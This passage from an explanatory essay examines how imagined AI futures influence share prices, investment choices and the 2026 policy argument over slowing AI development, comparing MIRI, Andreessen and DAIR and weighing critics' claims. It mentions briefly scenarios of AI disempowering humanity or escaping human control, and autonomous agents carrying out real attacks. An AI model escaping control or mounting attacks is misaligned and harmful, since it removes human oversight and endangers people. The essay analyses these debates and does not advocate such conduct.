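This is possible even though the note described an imaginary future. It could have drawn investors' attention to a danger they had ignored, or some traders could have sold because they expected others to. But it is hard to show that a note caused a particular price change. Suppose a software company's shares fell 5 percent on the day people were sharing the note, while the market fell 1 percent. If the shares usually stay within 2 percentage points of the market, the 4-point gap suggests that something affected the company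 that day, but it could have been a new AI product or a bad sales report instead of the note.

If the share prices of companies named in the Citrini note fell much more than those of similar companies it left out, the note would be a more likely cause. If prices recovered within days, it probably caused a brief scare rather than a lasting change in how investors valued the companies. Even then, the evidence would come from a single event. Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 model releases, and their main result still depended on a few dates. The note plausibly contributed to the fall, but the evidence doesn't justify attributing the whole fall to it.

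Scenarios could have a slower influence on what companies choose to build. An opinion article from the publisher O'Reilly argues that investors who think of AI as a normal technology will make different choices from those who expect a singularity. For example, investors have a reason to fund companies that help customers adapt if they expect business software to take decades to change, but not if they expect AI to replace most of those customers' staff in three years. This prediction is reasonable, but the article doesn't measure whether investors behave this way.

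### Whose interests the stories serve

Some critics think AI companies benefit from talk of catastrophe. An opinion article in The Wire Science argues that it costs a company much less to warn about a hypothetical disaster than to fix the harms its products already cause. A frightening story might also make a product sound more powerful.

An author's interests are a reason to check a claim more carefully, but they don't show that it is false. Interests can also motivate both warnings and dismissals. A company that warns about superintelligence may be asking for rules that would burden its smaller rivals, while a company that calls such warnings science fiction may be trying to avoid rules altogether.

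Oldenburg and Papyshev make a broader criticism. They compare texts by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns of extinction, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wants faster progress, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on harm to marginalised groups:

| | What happens otherwise | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | AI disempowers and kills humanity | Countries agree to halt or strictly limit development |
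| Andreessen | Society stagnates | Entrepreneurs build freely, with little regulation |
| DAIR | AI entrenches existing inequality | Communities shape research and can refuse harmful systems |

They argue that all three texts treat the future as nearly fixed unless people adopt each author's remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments consider. They would prefer governments to run small trials, record harms and revise rules as evidence comes in.

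Their comparison covers only one text from each camp, so it can't show that everyone in a camp thinks this way. It also makes the texts sound more fatalistic than they are. "If nobody stops this, everyone will die" is a conditional forecast that leaves the outcome to human choice. The criticism is more convincing about the remedies. A reader who accepts that extinction is possible might still prefer inspections to a worldwide halt, but a story with two endings makes such options easy to forget.

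The main reply to the criticism is that a debate without scenarios still relies on assumptions about the future. A government that waits for evidence of harm before acting, for example, assumes that the first serious harm will be small enough to recover from. Oldenburg and Papyshev answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and correctable, which is true but doesn't show that the next one will be.

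Unstated assumptions can also weaken support for a law. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that some scholars opposed California's AI safety bill because its justification was unconvincing to anyone who didn't share its "unstated premises". If the bill's supporters had described the future they feared, opponents could at least have argued about how likely it was. Stating assumptions doesn't make them neutral, so a government that asks for one scenario should also ask for others from people with different expectations.

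### Scenarios in the 2026 argument over pace

In 2026 people used scenarios to argue both for slowing AI development and for continuing it. Amodei's case for a slower pace relies on futures in which AI causes a catastrophe, and his case against a ban relies partly on one in which authoritarian states get ahead. Barak argues for narrow restrictions by imagining himself in 2030, looking back on a failure.

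Opponents of AI restrictions also rely on imagined futures. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that restrictions could escalate until governments decide what researchers may publish. They cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk as an early sign. This scenario deserves the same questions about how likely it is and which steps could stop it.

These examples show how people justify their positions, but not that a scenario led them to those positions. Amodei had expected very powerful AI for years, but he called for a slowdown only in September 2026, after autonomous agents had carried out real attacks. The scenario may still have affected how he understood those attacks. Someone who expects AI to escape human control will see them as an early warning, while someone who thinks of AI as a normal technology may see a security failure that calls for better defences.
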